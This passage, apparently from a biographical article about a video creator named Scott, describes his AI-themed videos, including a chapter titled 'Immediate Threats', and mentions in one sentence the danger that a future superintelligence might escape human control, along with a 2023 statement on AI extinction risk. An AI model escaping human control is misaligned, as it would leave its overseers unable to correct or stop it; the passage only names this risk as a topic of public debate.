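Scott also made a companion video for Nebula, advertised as "Testing AI So You Don't Have To", in which he tried out "all the different AI apps". He does not say in the description whether he went on to use any of them to make his videos.

The final subject was "Immediate Threats". Writers on AI often separate the harm that existing systems can do, such as spreading false information or taking people's work, from the danger that a future superintelligence might escape human control. The chapter title suggests the first kind. On 30 May 2023, the day after Scott posted the video, hundreds of AI researchers and executives drew attention to the more distant danger by signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside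 pandemics and nuclear war.

In his notes to these videos, Scott takes no position on that risk or on whether governments should regulate AI. He came closest in September 2021, in the notes to his video "The Future of War". After listing cyberattacks, drones with AI pilots and fighting in space, he called the future of war "weird. And terrifying."
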